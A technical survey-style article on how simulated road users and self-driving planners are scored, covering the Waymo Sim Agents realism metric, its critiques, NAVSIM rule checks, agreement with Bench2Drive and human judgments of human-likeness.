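*RoboPrompt* (2026) adds a penalty for rollouts that take too long, because successful ones may still contain oscillations or repeated gripper movements. The penalty restores sensitivity only to total time. The agent that drove at 12, 10 and 8 metres per second took the same number of steps as the commuter, so it would still get a perfect score for speed.

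## Scoring simulated road users against recorded traffic

Simulated road users have to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their skill, because developers use them to test planners. If every simulated driver is alert, a planner that pulls out too close to oncoming traffic will seem safe, because the oncoming drivers always brake for it. A real driver might be looking at a phone and not brake in time.

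Replayed recordings contain real human movement, but the replayed cars can't react to the planner. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that replayed drivers seem much more aggressive than real ones, because they never deviate from their recorded path. Rule-based drivers, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, give way too readily, so an aggressive planner can do well among them.

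Researchers had no agreed way to tell whether a simulated driver fell between these extremes. Montali and colleagues compared 13 earlier evaluation protocols, which combined displacement error, collision rates and other measures in different ways. Collision rate alone is a poor test of realism, since simulated cars that never move can have a rate of zero. In 2023, their team at Waymo launched the first public competition for simulated road users, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.

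### Thirty-two versions of eight seconds

Each scene in the challenge is a 9.1-second recording of real traffic, with ten observations per second. Entrants get the map and the first 1.1 seconds of movement. They then produce 32 simulations of the next 8 seconds, each with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The organisers hide the real ending of each test scene.

The drivers in a recorded scene might have acted differently, but the recording shows only one outcome, while a simulator can produce as many as the evaluator wants. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the official description of the challenge, therefore defines the task as matching a distribution. It calls a simulator realistic if it produces the same distribution of driving scenes as real traffic. This is tested by using the simulated outcomes to estimate the probability of the recorded one.

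Entrants must simulate in closed loop, updating every road user ten times a second in response to what the others just did. They must also keep the model of the self-driving car separate from the model of the traffic, so that a developer could later replace the car's planner. But they upload finished paths instead of software, so Montali and colleagues had to read each team's report to check whether it had followed these rules. Some entries broke them, including one of the best, MTR+++, which replanned only once every two seconds.

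The 2023 version of the score uses nine measurements.

| Group | Measurements |
| --- | --- |
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Distance to the nearest road user, time to collision, whether a collision occurs |
| Map | Distance to the road's edge, whether the road user leaves the road |

To score one car's speed, the evaluator calculates it at all 80 steps of all 32 rollouts and sorts the resulting 2,560 values into bins. Each bin's share of the values is the simulator's estimated probability of a speed in that range. The *likelihood* of the human's recorded speed at each step is the share of the bin it falls into.

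The next step is to average the logarithms of the likelihoods over time and convert the result back, which gives the geometric mean. Suppose there are only two recorded steps, and their speeds fall in bins holding 64% and 16% of the simulated values. The score for speed is

√(0.64 × 0.16) = 0.32.

The ordinary average would be 0.40. The geometric mean falls much faster than the ordinary average when the human does something the simulator rarely does. If the second bin held only 1% of the values, the score would be 0.08, while the ordinary average would still be about 0.33. An empty bin would reduce the score to zero, so the evaluator adds 0.1 to the count in every bin.

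Collisions and departures from the road are scored differently, because each rollout gives a single yes or no for each road user. If the human did not collide and the simulated car collides in 8 of its 32 rollouts, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is about 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75.

*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula. The geometric mean covers every step and every scored road user in the scene. The evaluator multiplies each measurement's result by a fixed weight and adds the products to get the scene's realism score. The final score is the ordinary average of the scene scores.

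### Why a perfect copy scores below 1

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second for four seconds and at 5 metres per second for the next four. If an entrant copied this recording into all 32 rollouts, half the simulated speeds would fall in one bin and half in another. Each recorded speed would have a likelihood of 0.5, so the copy would score 0.5 for speed even though it matches the recording at every moment. A copy scores 1 only for quantities that stay in the same bin throughout.

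This happens because the evaluator pools the values from all the steps. A separate histogram for each step would give the copy a score of 1, but Montali and colleagues decided against this because a simulated driver would then have to brake at the same tenth of a second as the human to score well.

Apart from the small effect of the added counts, no other set of rollouts can score higher than the copy on any measurement, because the histogram that makes a set of values most probable is the histogram of those values. The copy's score is therefore a practical ceiling. A perfect simulator would usually score lower, because the copy is made from the same recording it is scored against. If half of all drivers wait at a junction for the full eight seconds and half cross at a steady speed, a perfect simulator would do each in 16 rollouts and score 0.5 for speed, whatever the recorded driver did,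 while the copy would score 1. The gap between an entry's score and the copy's therefore overstates how much the entry could improve, though nobody knows by how much, because nobody knows what a perfect simulator would score over the whole test set.

The last step, averaging over scenes, can also favour an overconfident simulator if each scene has only one scored car, just as expected accuracy favours an overconfident chess model. This bias disappears in busier scenes, where the geometric mean covers many cars. Suppose six of the ten cars in a scene cross and four wait. A simulator in which each car crosses 60% of the time scores 0.51, while one in which every car always crosses scores about 0.02.

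### The 2023 results

The table shows some of the entries and baselines, with displacement errors in metres. The average error covers all 32 rollouts, and the minimum error is that of the closest rollout.

| Entry | Realism score | Average error | Minimum error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random positions | 0.155 | 50.74 | 50.71 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| Forecasting model, one future repeated 32 times | 0.575 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
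| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| MVTE, the best entry | 0.645 | 3.86 | 1.67 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.722 | 0 | 0 |

MVTE and an earlier version of the same model were the only entries trained in closed loop. Models trained in open loop tended to do worse the more often they replanned. The forecasting model in the table replanned twice a second and scored 0.575. When it replanned ten times a second, as the rules require, its score fell to 0.338. Replanning more often gave it more chances to plan from its own slightly wrong positions.

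Varying the simulated futures also raised the score. Montali and colleagues report that a forecasting model scored 11% higher with 32 different futures than with its most likely future repeated 32 times. The gain was larger for the version that replanned ten times a second, whose score rose from 0.338 to 0.421. MVTE added variety by randomly choosing one of three trained models for each rollout.

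Displacement error would have ranked the entries differently. MVTE's average error was about 80% higher than that of MTR+++, yet its realism score was better. A simulator that produces several plausible futures will often produce some that are far from what happened, so a high average error may only reflect this variety. However, entries with a lower minimum error tended to score higher for realism.

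The top row for realism is a copy of the recording, which is the kind of replayed traffic the challenge was meant to replace. The copied traffic can't react to the self-driving car, but this doesn't lower its score because the car also drives exactly as it did in the recording. Other entrants also supply their own model of the self-driving car. Montali and colleagues suggest testing future entries with planners that the entrants don't control. Without such a test, a good score is evidence that the traffic is realistic around a car that drives normally, but much weaker evidence about how the traffic would respond to a planner that stops for no reason.

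Some entrants also removed collisions after simulating them. One method, CAD, discarded futures that contained a crash and sampled new ones. This can hide crashes that the self-driving car caused, so a developer using such a simulator might think a poor planner was safe.

### Changes to the score

Waymo has revised the calculation several times, and old leaderboards keep their old scores.

| Version | Main changes |
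| --- | --- |
| V0, used for the 2023 competition | Original calculation |
| V1, December 2023 | More accurate checks for collisions and leaving the road |
| 2024 | Smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, and rounded shapes instead of boxes in collision checks |
| 2025 | A tenth measurement, for running red lights, and time to collision for vehicles only |

Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* preserves the original leaderboard, and the 2024 edition of *Sim Agents* describes the smoother estimates and rounded shapes. The 2023 results above are V1 scores.

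The weights have changed too, which is why sources appear to disagree about them. Montali and colleagues say that collisions and leaving the road each count twice as much as any other measurement, and their published totals fit weights of 0.18 for each of these two and 0.09 for each of the other seven. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the 2025 weights as 0.25 each for collisions and leaving the road, 0.10 each for distance to the nearest road user and time to collision, and 0.05 for each of the other six. These weights reproduce the paper's reported total exactly. Collisions and leaving the road therefore made up 36% of the score in 2023 and 50% in 2025.

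The version can change a score substantially. A car that continues at constant speed and direction scored 0.287 in the 2023 results and 0.3985 in a comparison on the 2025 leaderboard in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026). *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator. This is higher than MVTE's 0.645, but it doesn't mean that SUMO would have won in 2023. The choice of scenes can also differ. *TerraZero* (2026), a study of training without demonstrations, reports its 2023-version and 2024-version scores in separate tables, each with its own selection of scenes.

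Waymo's *Challenges* says the company is holding no formal competition in 2026 but the leaderboards remain open, and the latest version is from 2025. Pei and colleagues' model, SMART-R1, ranked first when they submitted it, with a score of 0.7858. The top eight published entries in their comparison ranged from 0.7814 to 0.7858. SMART-R1 still scored highest, at 0.7855, among the models that Lu, Zhu and Wang compared in July 2026. They also list 0.8330 for a copy of the recordings, but they credit that figure to a 2024 paper, so it may come from an earlier version.

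The eight entries span only 0.0044, so with a weight of 0.25, a change of less than 0.02 in the collision likelihood would move an entry from eighth place to first. SMART-R1 improved on an earlier stage of the same model by about 0.0012, and roughly three-quarters of that came from better scores for collisions and leaving the road. An evaluator who wants to know whether SMART-R1's drivers accelerate or turn more like people should look at the acceleration and turning scores separately, where the differences are tiny.

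### Training on the score

SMART-R1 reached first place partly by using the realism score as a reward. Pei and colleagues first trained the model to imitate recorded traffic, then let it simulate scenes and reinforced rollouts that scored above 0.77. They finished with another round of imitation, because training on the score alone could make the model forget some of what it had learned from the recordings.

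Ahmadi and colleagues also train on the score, but it describes a group of 32 rollouts and doesn't show which of them helped. Their method therefore recalculates the score 32 times, leaving out a different rollout each time. A rollout gets a positive reward if removing it lowers the score more than usual. It can be rewarded for adding a plausible behaviour that the others lack, even if it ends far from the recorded path.

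This makes the realism score a reward function for human-like driving, although imitation learning was supposed to work without one. It also makes any flaw in the score more harmful. If the evaluator has made a mistake, a simulator trained only on recordings might be penalised for driving sensibly, but one trained on the score could learn to reproduce the mistake.

### Collisions that probably never happened

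In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse looked for such flaws by changing recorded behaviour in known ways and rescoring it. Cornelisse mainly wants to evaluate policies that will drive real cars and need to blend in with people. The challenge has a different purpose, as Cornelisse acknowledges, so some of the criticisms may not apply to it.

The most serious finding is that in 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories themselves contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse counted only road users that the dataset marks as suitable for prediction, and expects that including the others would give even more false events.

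Nearly all of these collisions must be labelling errors, for example where the estimated outlines of two parked cars overlap. The recordings come from ordinary traffic, and if 4.2% of drivers really crashed in every nine-second recording, the average driver would crash about once every three and a half minutes. Some of the departures from the road may be real, since people pull into driveways and cut across kerbs.

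The amount of noise depends heavily on which road users an evaluator counts. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, left out stationary vehicles because their outlines often overlap from the start. Among the moving road users in their sample, only 0.56% collided and 1.59% left the road. The study used different scenes and a different test for leaving the road, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but stationary vehicles probably account for much of the noise.

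A simulator doesn't need to reproduce recording errors to match human driving, so this criticism applies even if one accepts the challenge's goal. An evaluator can reduce the problem by removing scenes with impossible events, or by checking a sample by hand to estimate how many recorded events are real. But deleting every recorded collision would also remove the few genuine ones.

### One crash or many

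Cornelisse next took scenes with no recorded collisions or departures from the road and copied each recording 32 times. The copies scored 0.820, and a random policy scored 0.454. Adding one collision to every rollout reduced the copies' score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every step of a single rollout barely changed the copies' score.

The formula explains both results. When every rollout contains a collision, the likelihood of the collision-free recording falls almost to 0, and the total loses nearly all of the 0.25 that this measurement can contribute. When only one of the 32 rollouts contains collisions, no matter how many, the other 31 still match the recording, so the likelihood stays at about 0.97 and the total loses less than 0.01.

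The score correctly distinguishes a driver who crashes in 3% of possible futures from one who crashes in all of them, a difference that matters a great deal for a simulator. Cornelisse argues that colliding ten times is much worse than colliding once, and that the score should reflect this. But counting the steps in collision would measure severity poorly, since two cars that scrape and stop may overlap for longer than two that hit each other at speed.

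The complaint is still reasonable, because a gentle scrape and a head-on crash both count as one collision, and a developer testing a planner would want the simulator to produce them in realistic proportions. It would be useful to measure impact speed as well, though the recordings contain too few real crashes to determine a realistic distribution of speeds.

### Braking at the wrong moment

Pooling over time also discards information about when things happen. Suppose a cyclist pulls out in front of the commuter two seconds into a recording, and she brakes at once. A simulated driver who brakes just as hard but three seconds later has nearly the same histograms of speed and acceleration. Distance measurements may reveal the difference, because the late driver gets closer to the cyclist.

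Montali and colleagues made this choice deliberately, and it suits their purpose up to a point. A driver who sets off from traffic lights half a second later than the recorded driver is just as realistic. But people's actions depend on what others have just done, and a simulator that gets the order of actions wrong doesn't match the distribution of human driving. Cornelisse suggests measuring coordination directly, including how drivers yield and which gaps they accept. For instance, an evaluator could compare the simulated and recorded delays between one car braking and the car behind it braking. This would not penalize an interaction for starting late, but it would still detect a driver who reacts late.

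Cornelisse also objects, less convincingly, that the score compares each simulated driver with a single recorded future when several may be equally reasonable. A sensible simulator can therefore get a low score in any one scene by bad luck. Over tens of thousands of scenes, however, each reasonable choice appears in the recordings about as often as people make it, so a simulator that includes them all should do well. The exception is the bias towards overconfidence in scenes with few cars.

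Cornelisse also found that the likelihood jumps when a small change moves a value across the edge of a bin. Smoothing the histograms would fix this without changing the purpose of the score.

### The driver who never errs

Cornelisse's best-known result combines several of these problems. For the same 5,000 noisy scenes, Cornelisse copied the recordings but marked every collision and every departure from the road as absent. This imaginary driver, who behaves exactly like a person but without the mistakes, scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

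The rank is only a rough guide, because Cornelisse used training scenes and nine measurements, while the 2025 leaderboard uses test scenes and ten measurements. The experiment also changed only the event labels and left the cars' positions as they were, so it tests the formula more than it tests any driver that could exist.

The score is low because of how the formula treats events that never occur in the simulation. Suppose a scene has ten scored cars, and a labelling error shows one of them colliding. If the simulator produces no collisions, nine of the cars get a likelihood of about 0.997 and the tenth gets about 0.003. The geometric mean is 0.56, so the false label removes 44% of the scene's collision score, or 0.11 of its total. If the tenth car crashed in just one of its 32 rollouts, the mean would rise to 0.71. A simulator can therefore score higher by including an occasional crash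 wherever a false label is likely.

Leading entries probably avoid most of this loss because many labelling errors are predictable. A parked car whose outline extends beyond the road in the first second usually still does in the next eight. SMART-R1's likelihood score for leaving the road is 0.955, which would be hard to achieve without learning some of this pattern.

The simulated driver that never makes mistakes should lose points for leaving out the recorded collisions only if those collisions really happened. Cornelisse considers this driver an ideal simulated road user because a developer could control it easily. But a planner tested only among perfect drivers would never encounter a distracted driver who fails to brake for it. Montali and colleagues warn that methods designed to minimise collisions may remove rare, dangerous human driving from the simulation.

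Nearly all of them are false, so the challenge penalises this driver mostly for failing to reproduce bad labels. Cornelisse's result is a sound objection to the score, but it doesn't justify removing human error from simulated traffic. The 5,000 scenes amount to less than 13 hours of recording, in which real crashes should be very rare. Waymo's dataset therefore has too few real crashes and too many bad labels to show whether a simulator crashes as often as people do. Developers would need crash statistics or recordings chosen for their near misses.

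Cornelisse recommends treating safety as a fixed requirement and measuring human-likeness separately. This suits a planner better than a simulated road user. For simulated traffic, the equivalent is to report the collision rate separately and compare it with a trustworthy human rate. A rate far below the human one counts as a fault, as does a rate above it.

### Alternatives from 2026

Wang, Xiang and colleagues propose similar measures. They pool the speed, turning speed and distance to the nearest road user for all moving road users in the simulated scenes, then compare each distribution with the recorded one using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also report how many road users and how many scenes have a collision, a departure from the road or a traffic-light violation, which includes waiting at a green light.

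They used these measures to test CRAFT, a method that steers an existing simulator away from abnormal behaviour. CRAFT runs the simulator many times, labels events such as crashes and unexplained stops, and trains a second network to recognise the actions that lead to them. During simulation, that network makes such actions less likely. The table shows CRAFT's effect on CAT-K, a simulator trained by imitation.

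| Measure | Recordings | CAT-K | CAT-K with CRAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| Scenes with a departure from the road | 14.4% | 19.5% | 16.6% |
| Scenes with a traffic-light violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| Distance from recorded speeds | 0 | 0.0102 | 0.0092 |
| Distance from recorded gaps between road users | 0 | 0.0053 | 0.0069 |
| Challenge's realism score | – | 0.765 | 0.719 |

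CRAFT brought all three event rates closer to those in the recordings, yet the realism score fell. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to how the score rewards behaviour that resembles the recording, even where that behaviour makes no sense in the simulation. In one scene, a recorded car slows down, probably for an obstruction that the sensors didn't capture, and disappears from the recording after about four seconds. CAT-K reproduces the slowing and eventually stops in the middle of an empty road. With CRAFT, the car keeps going, but it scores 0.510, compared with 0.612 for the stopped car.

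That example is a fair criticism of the challenge, since people don't usually stop in the middle of an empty road. But it can't explain the whole fall, because CRAFT also seems to have made the rollouts less varied. With CAT-K alone, the average displacement error was 3.88 metres and the closest of the 32 rollouts was 1.99 metres away. With CRAFT, the figures were 3.55 and 3.34, so the closest rollout was hardly better than the average one. A simulator that produces 32 similar futures should lose points in a test of whether it covers the range of human behaviour. The new measures can miss this loss of variety because they pool all the scenes, so a simulator could always do the same thing in a given situation and still have the right overall mixture of speeds.

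Pooling can hide other faults too. If a simulator made drivers go too fast near a school and too slow on a main road, the errors could cancel out in the overall distribution. Montali and colleagues tried distances between whole datasets and found them insensitive. The event rates also need careful interpretation. Wang, Xiang and colleagues treat lower rates as better, so a simulator with no violations would look best in their table, even though people commit some. They also trained CRAFT with labels similar to the ones they used to score it.

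Other researchers keep the challenge's score but don't rely on it alone. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, including Cornelisse (2026), plot realism against the share of trips in which the car reaches its goal. They keep every version of a policy that no other version beats on both measures, and let developers choose among them. The two measures can favour different policies. In separate tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 for realism, and self-play with a little human data scored 0.725. The imitation model, however, collided more and completed fewer trips.

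Lu, Zhu and Wang add checks for a simulator whose drivers a developer can adjust, for example to make them more cautious. They measured whether each adjustment had the intended effect. In an early version, the setting for lower speeds appeared to have a very strong effect because it brought 76% of the adjusted road users almost to a standstill. They now report the share of stalled road users and the average speed alongside the main result. In the final version, road users with the same setting kept about 95% of their recorded speed.

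## Checking driving plans against rules

A self-driving car's planner doesn't have to reproduce human mistakes, so an evaluator can test whether its plan is acceptable instead of how closely it follows the recorded drive. Displacement error penalises even safe deviations from the human's path, and it was a poor guide to driving performance in earlier comparisons. To check a plan against rules, the evaluator simulates it and looks for collisions, departures from the road, slow progress and harsh braking. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name that combines these checks into one score.

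### Five checks on one plan

In each of about 12,000 test scenes, the planner receives camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It outputs a path for the next four seconds and can't revise it. A simulated controller then drives a model of the car along that path while the other road users move as they did in the recording. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) defines the five checks.

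| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting an object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 |
| Progress (EP) | Distance along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 1 if the car is always more than 0.9 seconds from a collision at its current speed and direction, otherwise 0 |
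| Comfort (C) | 1 if acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, stay within set limits, otherwise 0 |

The collision check ignores cars that run into the planner's car from behind, because a replayed driver can't brake. The score for a scene is

NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12.

Suppose a plan takes the car 18 metres through the junction, where PDM-Closed could have covered 24, so EP is 0.75. The car hits nothing, stays on the road and accelerates gently, but at one moment it is 0.6 seconds from hitting a cyclist. TTC is therefore 0, and the score is

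1 × 1 × (5 × 0.75 + 5 × 0 + 2 × 1) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.48.

The same plan would score 0.90 with a wider gap to the cyclist, and 0 if one corner of the car crossed the kerb.

The weights specify how much of one criterion to trade for another, which a list of separate criteria does not. Failing the comfort check lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the possible progress, so at this junction one hard stop is equivalent to losing 9.6 metres of progress.

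The benchmark's total score is the average of the scene scores, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating it from the averages of the separate checks. For UniAD, one of the planners in the original study, that method gives 79.3 out of 100, while the correct total is 83.4. The result is too low because one bad plan often fails several checks at once.

Human drivers score 94.8 and lose almost all of the missing points on progress. Their results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision are perfect because the benchmark leaves out every scene where the human scored below 80. It excludes these scenes because such low scores often come from labelling errors. It also leaves out scenes where a car could score above 80 by holding its speed and direction, which makes it harder for a planner to do well without observing the road. A network that received only the car's own motion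 and the instruction scored 65.6, compared with about 84 for planners with cameras.

### Exempting rules the human broke

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended the score with checks for driving in the correct direction (DDC), obeying traffic lights (TLC) and keeping to the lane (LK). They also replaced the comfort check with two measures of smoothness, HC and EC. The second compares consecutive plans. The extended score is

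One rule-based score for a driving plan is NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) ÷ 16. The first four terms measure whether the plan avoids at-fault collisions (NC), stays in the drivable area (DAC), follows the direction of traffic (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). Because these terms multiply the rest, a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The remaining terms form a weighted average of progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK), history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC).

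Before combining the results, the evaluator changes the plan's result to 1 on any check that the human driver failed in the same scene. The formula in *Vault* (2026) applies this exemption to every check except EC. If the plan with 0.75 for progress fails only the lane check, it scores 12.75 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.80, or 14.75 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.92 if the human failed that check too.

The exemption is meant for labelling errors and for sensible departures from the rules, such as using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide real failures, since people don't always drive safely. When the human driver breaks a rule, the exemption also excuses any violation of that rule by the plan, not just the same one. If a labelling error makes the human driver appear to hit a parked car, a plan that hits a real cyclist in that scene passes the collision check.

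*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a numerical fault, triggered by one combination of software versions, sent simulated cars kilometres off course, including the car that replayed the human's path. The human therefore failed the road, direction and lane checks in nearly every scene, and the exemption gave every planner full marks on them. A blind planner, which drove straight ahead and ignored all other road users, scored 79.6, while the replay of the human scored 74.0. When the researchers bypassed the faulty calculation, the blind planner scored 13.3 and the replay scored 88.9. On a smaller set of scenes, repairing the fault put the blind planner back in last place even with the exemption still switched on. As in open-loop tests, including a blind baseline is an easy way to catch such problems.

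The extended benchmark also tests recovery, which a single four-second plan can't show. Cao and colleagues rendered artificial camera images from positions around the place the human had reached after four seconds. The planner makes a new plan from each position, and the positions nearest the end of its first plan count most. The evaluator multiplies the scores from the two stages, so 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second gives 0.54. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores on nuPlan, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. That test left out the traffic-light, lane and EC checks, which nuPlan doesn't support.

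### What remains of imitation

Neither formula includes the distance to the human's path. Suppose the commuter slows early, covers 18 of a possible 24 metres and passes every other check. A perfect copy of her scores 0.90 on the original formula, while a car that keeps its speed and safely covers all 24 metres scores 1. Her slowing may be a signal to the oncoming driver, but his replayed car moves the same way whether or not the car being tested slows. The faster car therefore scores higher, and its score doesn't reflect the convention it has broken.

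A planner can score higher than people. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested TOAD, a method that searches for the plan with the highest predicted score. It averaged 94.9.

Human driving still influences the score. The comfort limits come from human drivers, the benchmark keeps only scenes that the human handled well, and the extended version waives a check when the human failed it. Once a planner passes the checks, however, driving more like the human does not raise its score.

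Some training methods now give imitation a similarly small role. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a training reward that weights imitation at 0.1 and the other terms at 0.5 or 1, with the stated aim of putting safety before style.

### Agreement with Bench2Drive

A four-second plan may pass every check and still lead to trouble later. Bench2Drive tests for this in closed loop, on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react to the car. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

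In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete scores on both benchmarks.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Progress | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
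| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The NAVSIM score ranks the planners in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical orders. The correlation is 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for collisions alone.

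Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for displacement error across seven planners, but their printed table gives a weaker one. The squared differences in rank add up to 64, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 64 ÷ (7 × 48) ≈ −0.14. Even this weak tendency for planners with less error to drive better depends on one planner with a very large error. Without that planner, the correlation is +0.37, so planners with more error tended to drive better. These results don't directly compare displacement error with rule checks, because only three planners appear in both comparisons and the seven were scored under a stricter version of Bench2Drive.

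Eight planners are also too few to show which measure predicts best. The usual approximation gives 95% ranges for the correlations of about 0.5 to 0.98 for the NAVSIM score, 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions, and these ranges overlap heavily. Leaving out just SafeDrive raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to 0.67. The collision results differ by less than two points across the eight planners, and a planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points from run to run.

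NAVSIM sets progress to zero for any plan that hits a road user or leaves the road, so the progress column partly measures safety and doesn't show that progress matters more than safety. Zhu and colleagues give the example of NoRD, a planner whose reported progress rose after further training even though its plans became slower and shorter. The increase came from the share of plans that passed the collision and road checks, which rose by about 11 percentage points.

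SafeDrive's rankings differ most clearly between the two benchmarks. On NAVSIM, it has the best results of the eight planners for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it comes only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive is too cautious and loses points in closed loop for driving too slowly and running out of time. There is little evidence for this, although an over-cautious planner could do well on four-second plans and then block a junction. The version of Bench2Drive in the comparison relaxes the time limit and reports slow driving separately from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than five of the other planners, including two that beat it on Bench2Drive. Its logged infractions would show whether slow driving was the problem.

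Even a perfect correlation would show only that two designed scores agree. Both apply a multiplicative penalty for collisions and give credit for distance covered, so some agreement is built in. The original validation of NAVSIM against nuPlan has the same limitation, because the NAVSIM score is a faster reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score. Two scores can agree completely and still be wrong if both omit something, such as how closely a car passes a cyclist while staying within the limits. Testing whether they measure good driving requires outside evidence, such as crash records or people's ratings of the plans.

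### A reward under another name

People chose the NAVSIM formula's terms and weights, so a critic can fairly call it a hand-made reward function. Developers already use it as one. *FlowR2A* (2026), for example, uses the score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the result.

The formula gives mixed results on the sanity checks for driving rewards. It correctly scores a parked car (7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.58) above one that hits somebody (0). But a planner that drives perfectly in 60% of scenes and crashes in the other 40% averages 0.60, which is higher than the parked car's score. Smaller trade-offs matter more in practice. For a planner with 85% progress and no other faults, one extra crash per hundred scenes lowers the average score by about 0.009, and about 2.3 percentage points more progress in the other scenes makes up the difference. A hundred scenes is less than seven minutes of driving.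 Averaging across scenes lets a planner make up for a crash, even though multiplying by the collision check prevents this within a scene.

Zhu and colleagues show that training a planner on the score can make parts of its driving worse. The original formula gives no weight to driving direction, and in 42 matched pairs of plans, driving an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way barely changed the score. Using the score as a training reward raised the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner from 86.3 to 90.5 but worsened its results for direction and lane keeping. NoRD improved on both, so the decline isn't inevitable.

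They also tested the planners in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes. With a controller that smooths the requested path, as NAVSIM's does, ReCogDrive's score rose from 0.58 to 0.80 after training. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly as requested, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.45 after training. Training may have made the planner dependent on the controller's smoothing.

One argument for rule scores is that training a planner only on recordings does not reward it for exploiting what the formula omits. A formula can also be useful for scoring even if it is difficult to train on. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training directly on the extended score could be unstable, because one violation reduces the whole reward to zero. The choice of weights may also matter less than it seems, since the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM competition kept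 their places when the organisers weighted the averaged checks equally.

The objection is convincing against the total score, but much less so against the separate checks. An evaluator can report that a planner crashes in 2% of scenes without deciding how many metres of progress would offset a crash. The separate results are also enough to set safety limits first and compare driving style afterwards. If a team has trained its planner on the NAVSIM score, a high total mainly shows that the training worked, so the evaluator should rely on checks the reward did not include.

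## Asking people to judge the behaviour

A rule check covers only what somebody thought to write down. The NAVSIM formula, for example, has no penalty for a car that waits with its front over the give-way line, but a cyclist who watched a video of this would probably object. To find problems that the rules miss, an evaluator can show people the behaviour and ask what they think.

People's judgements depend on the question they are asked. "Does this look human?" suits a simulated road user, and "Is this good driving?" suits a planner. A commuter who creeps over the stop line looks human but drives badly, while a car that always stops exactly ten centimetres short of it drives well but may look like a machine.

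### Telling people from programs

Tests of human-likeness go back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed that a judge question a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to a video game in which a character has to cross a large map to reach a marked goal. Sixty judges watched pairs of videos side by side. For each pair, they chose the video more likely to show a human player, explained their choice and rated their certainty. Each judge saw six pairs with a human and an agent and four pairs with two different agents, for a total of 600 judgments.

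Both agents had learned by reinforcement learning to reach the goal quickly. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene.

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, repeated the test with 192 crowd workers and added a third agent. The researchers had found three giveaways in videos of the older agents: sudden turns, collisions with walls and unexpectedly slow movement. The new agent's reward penalised each of these, and the agent could steer in finer steps.

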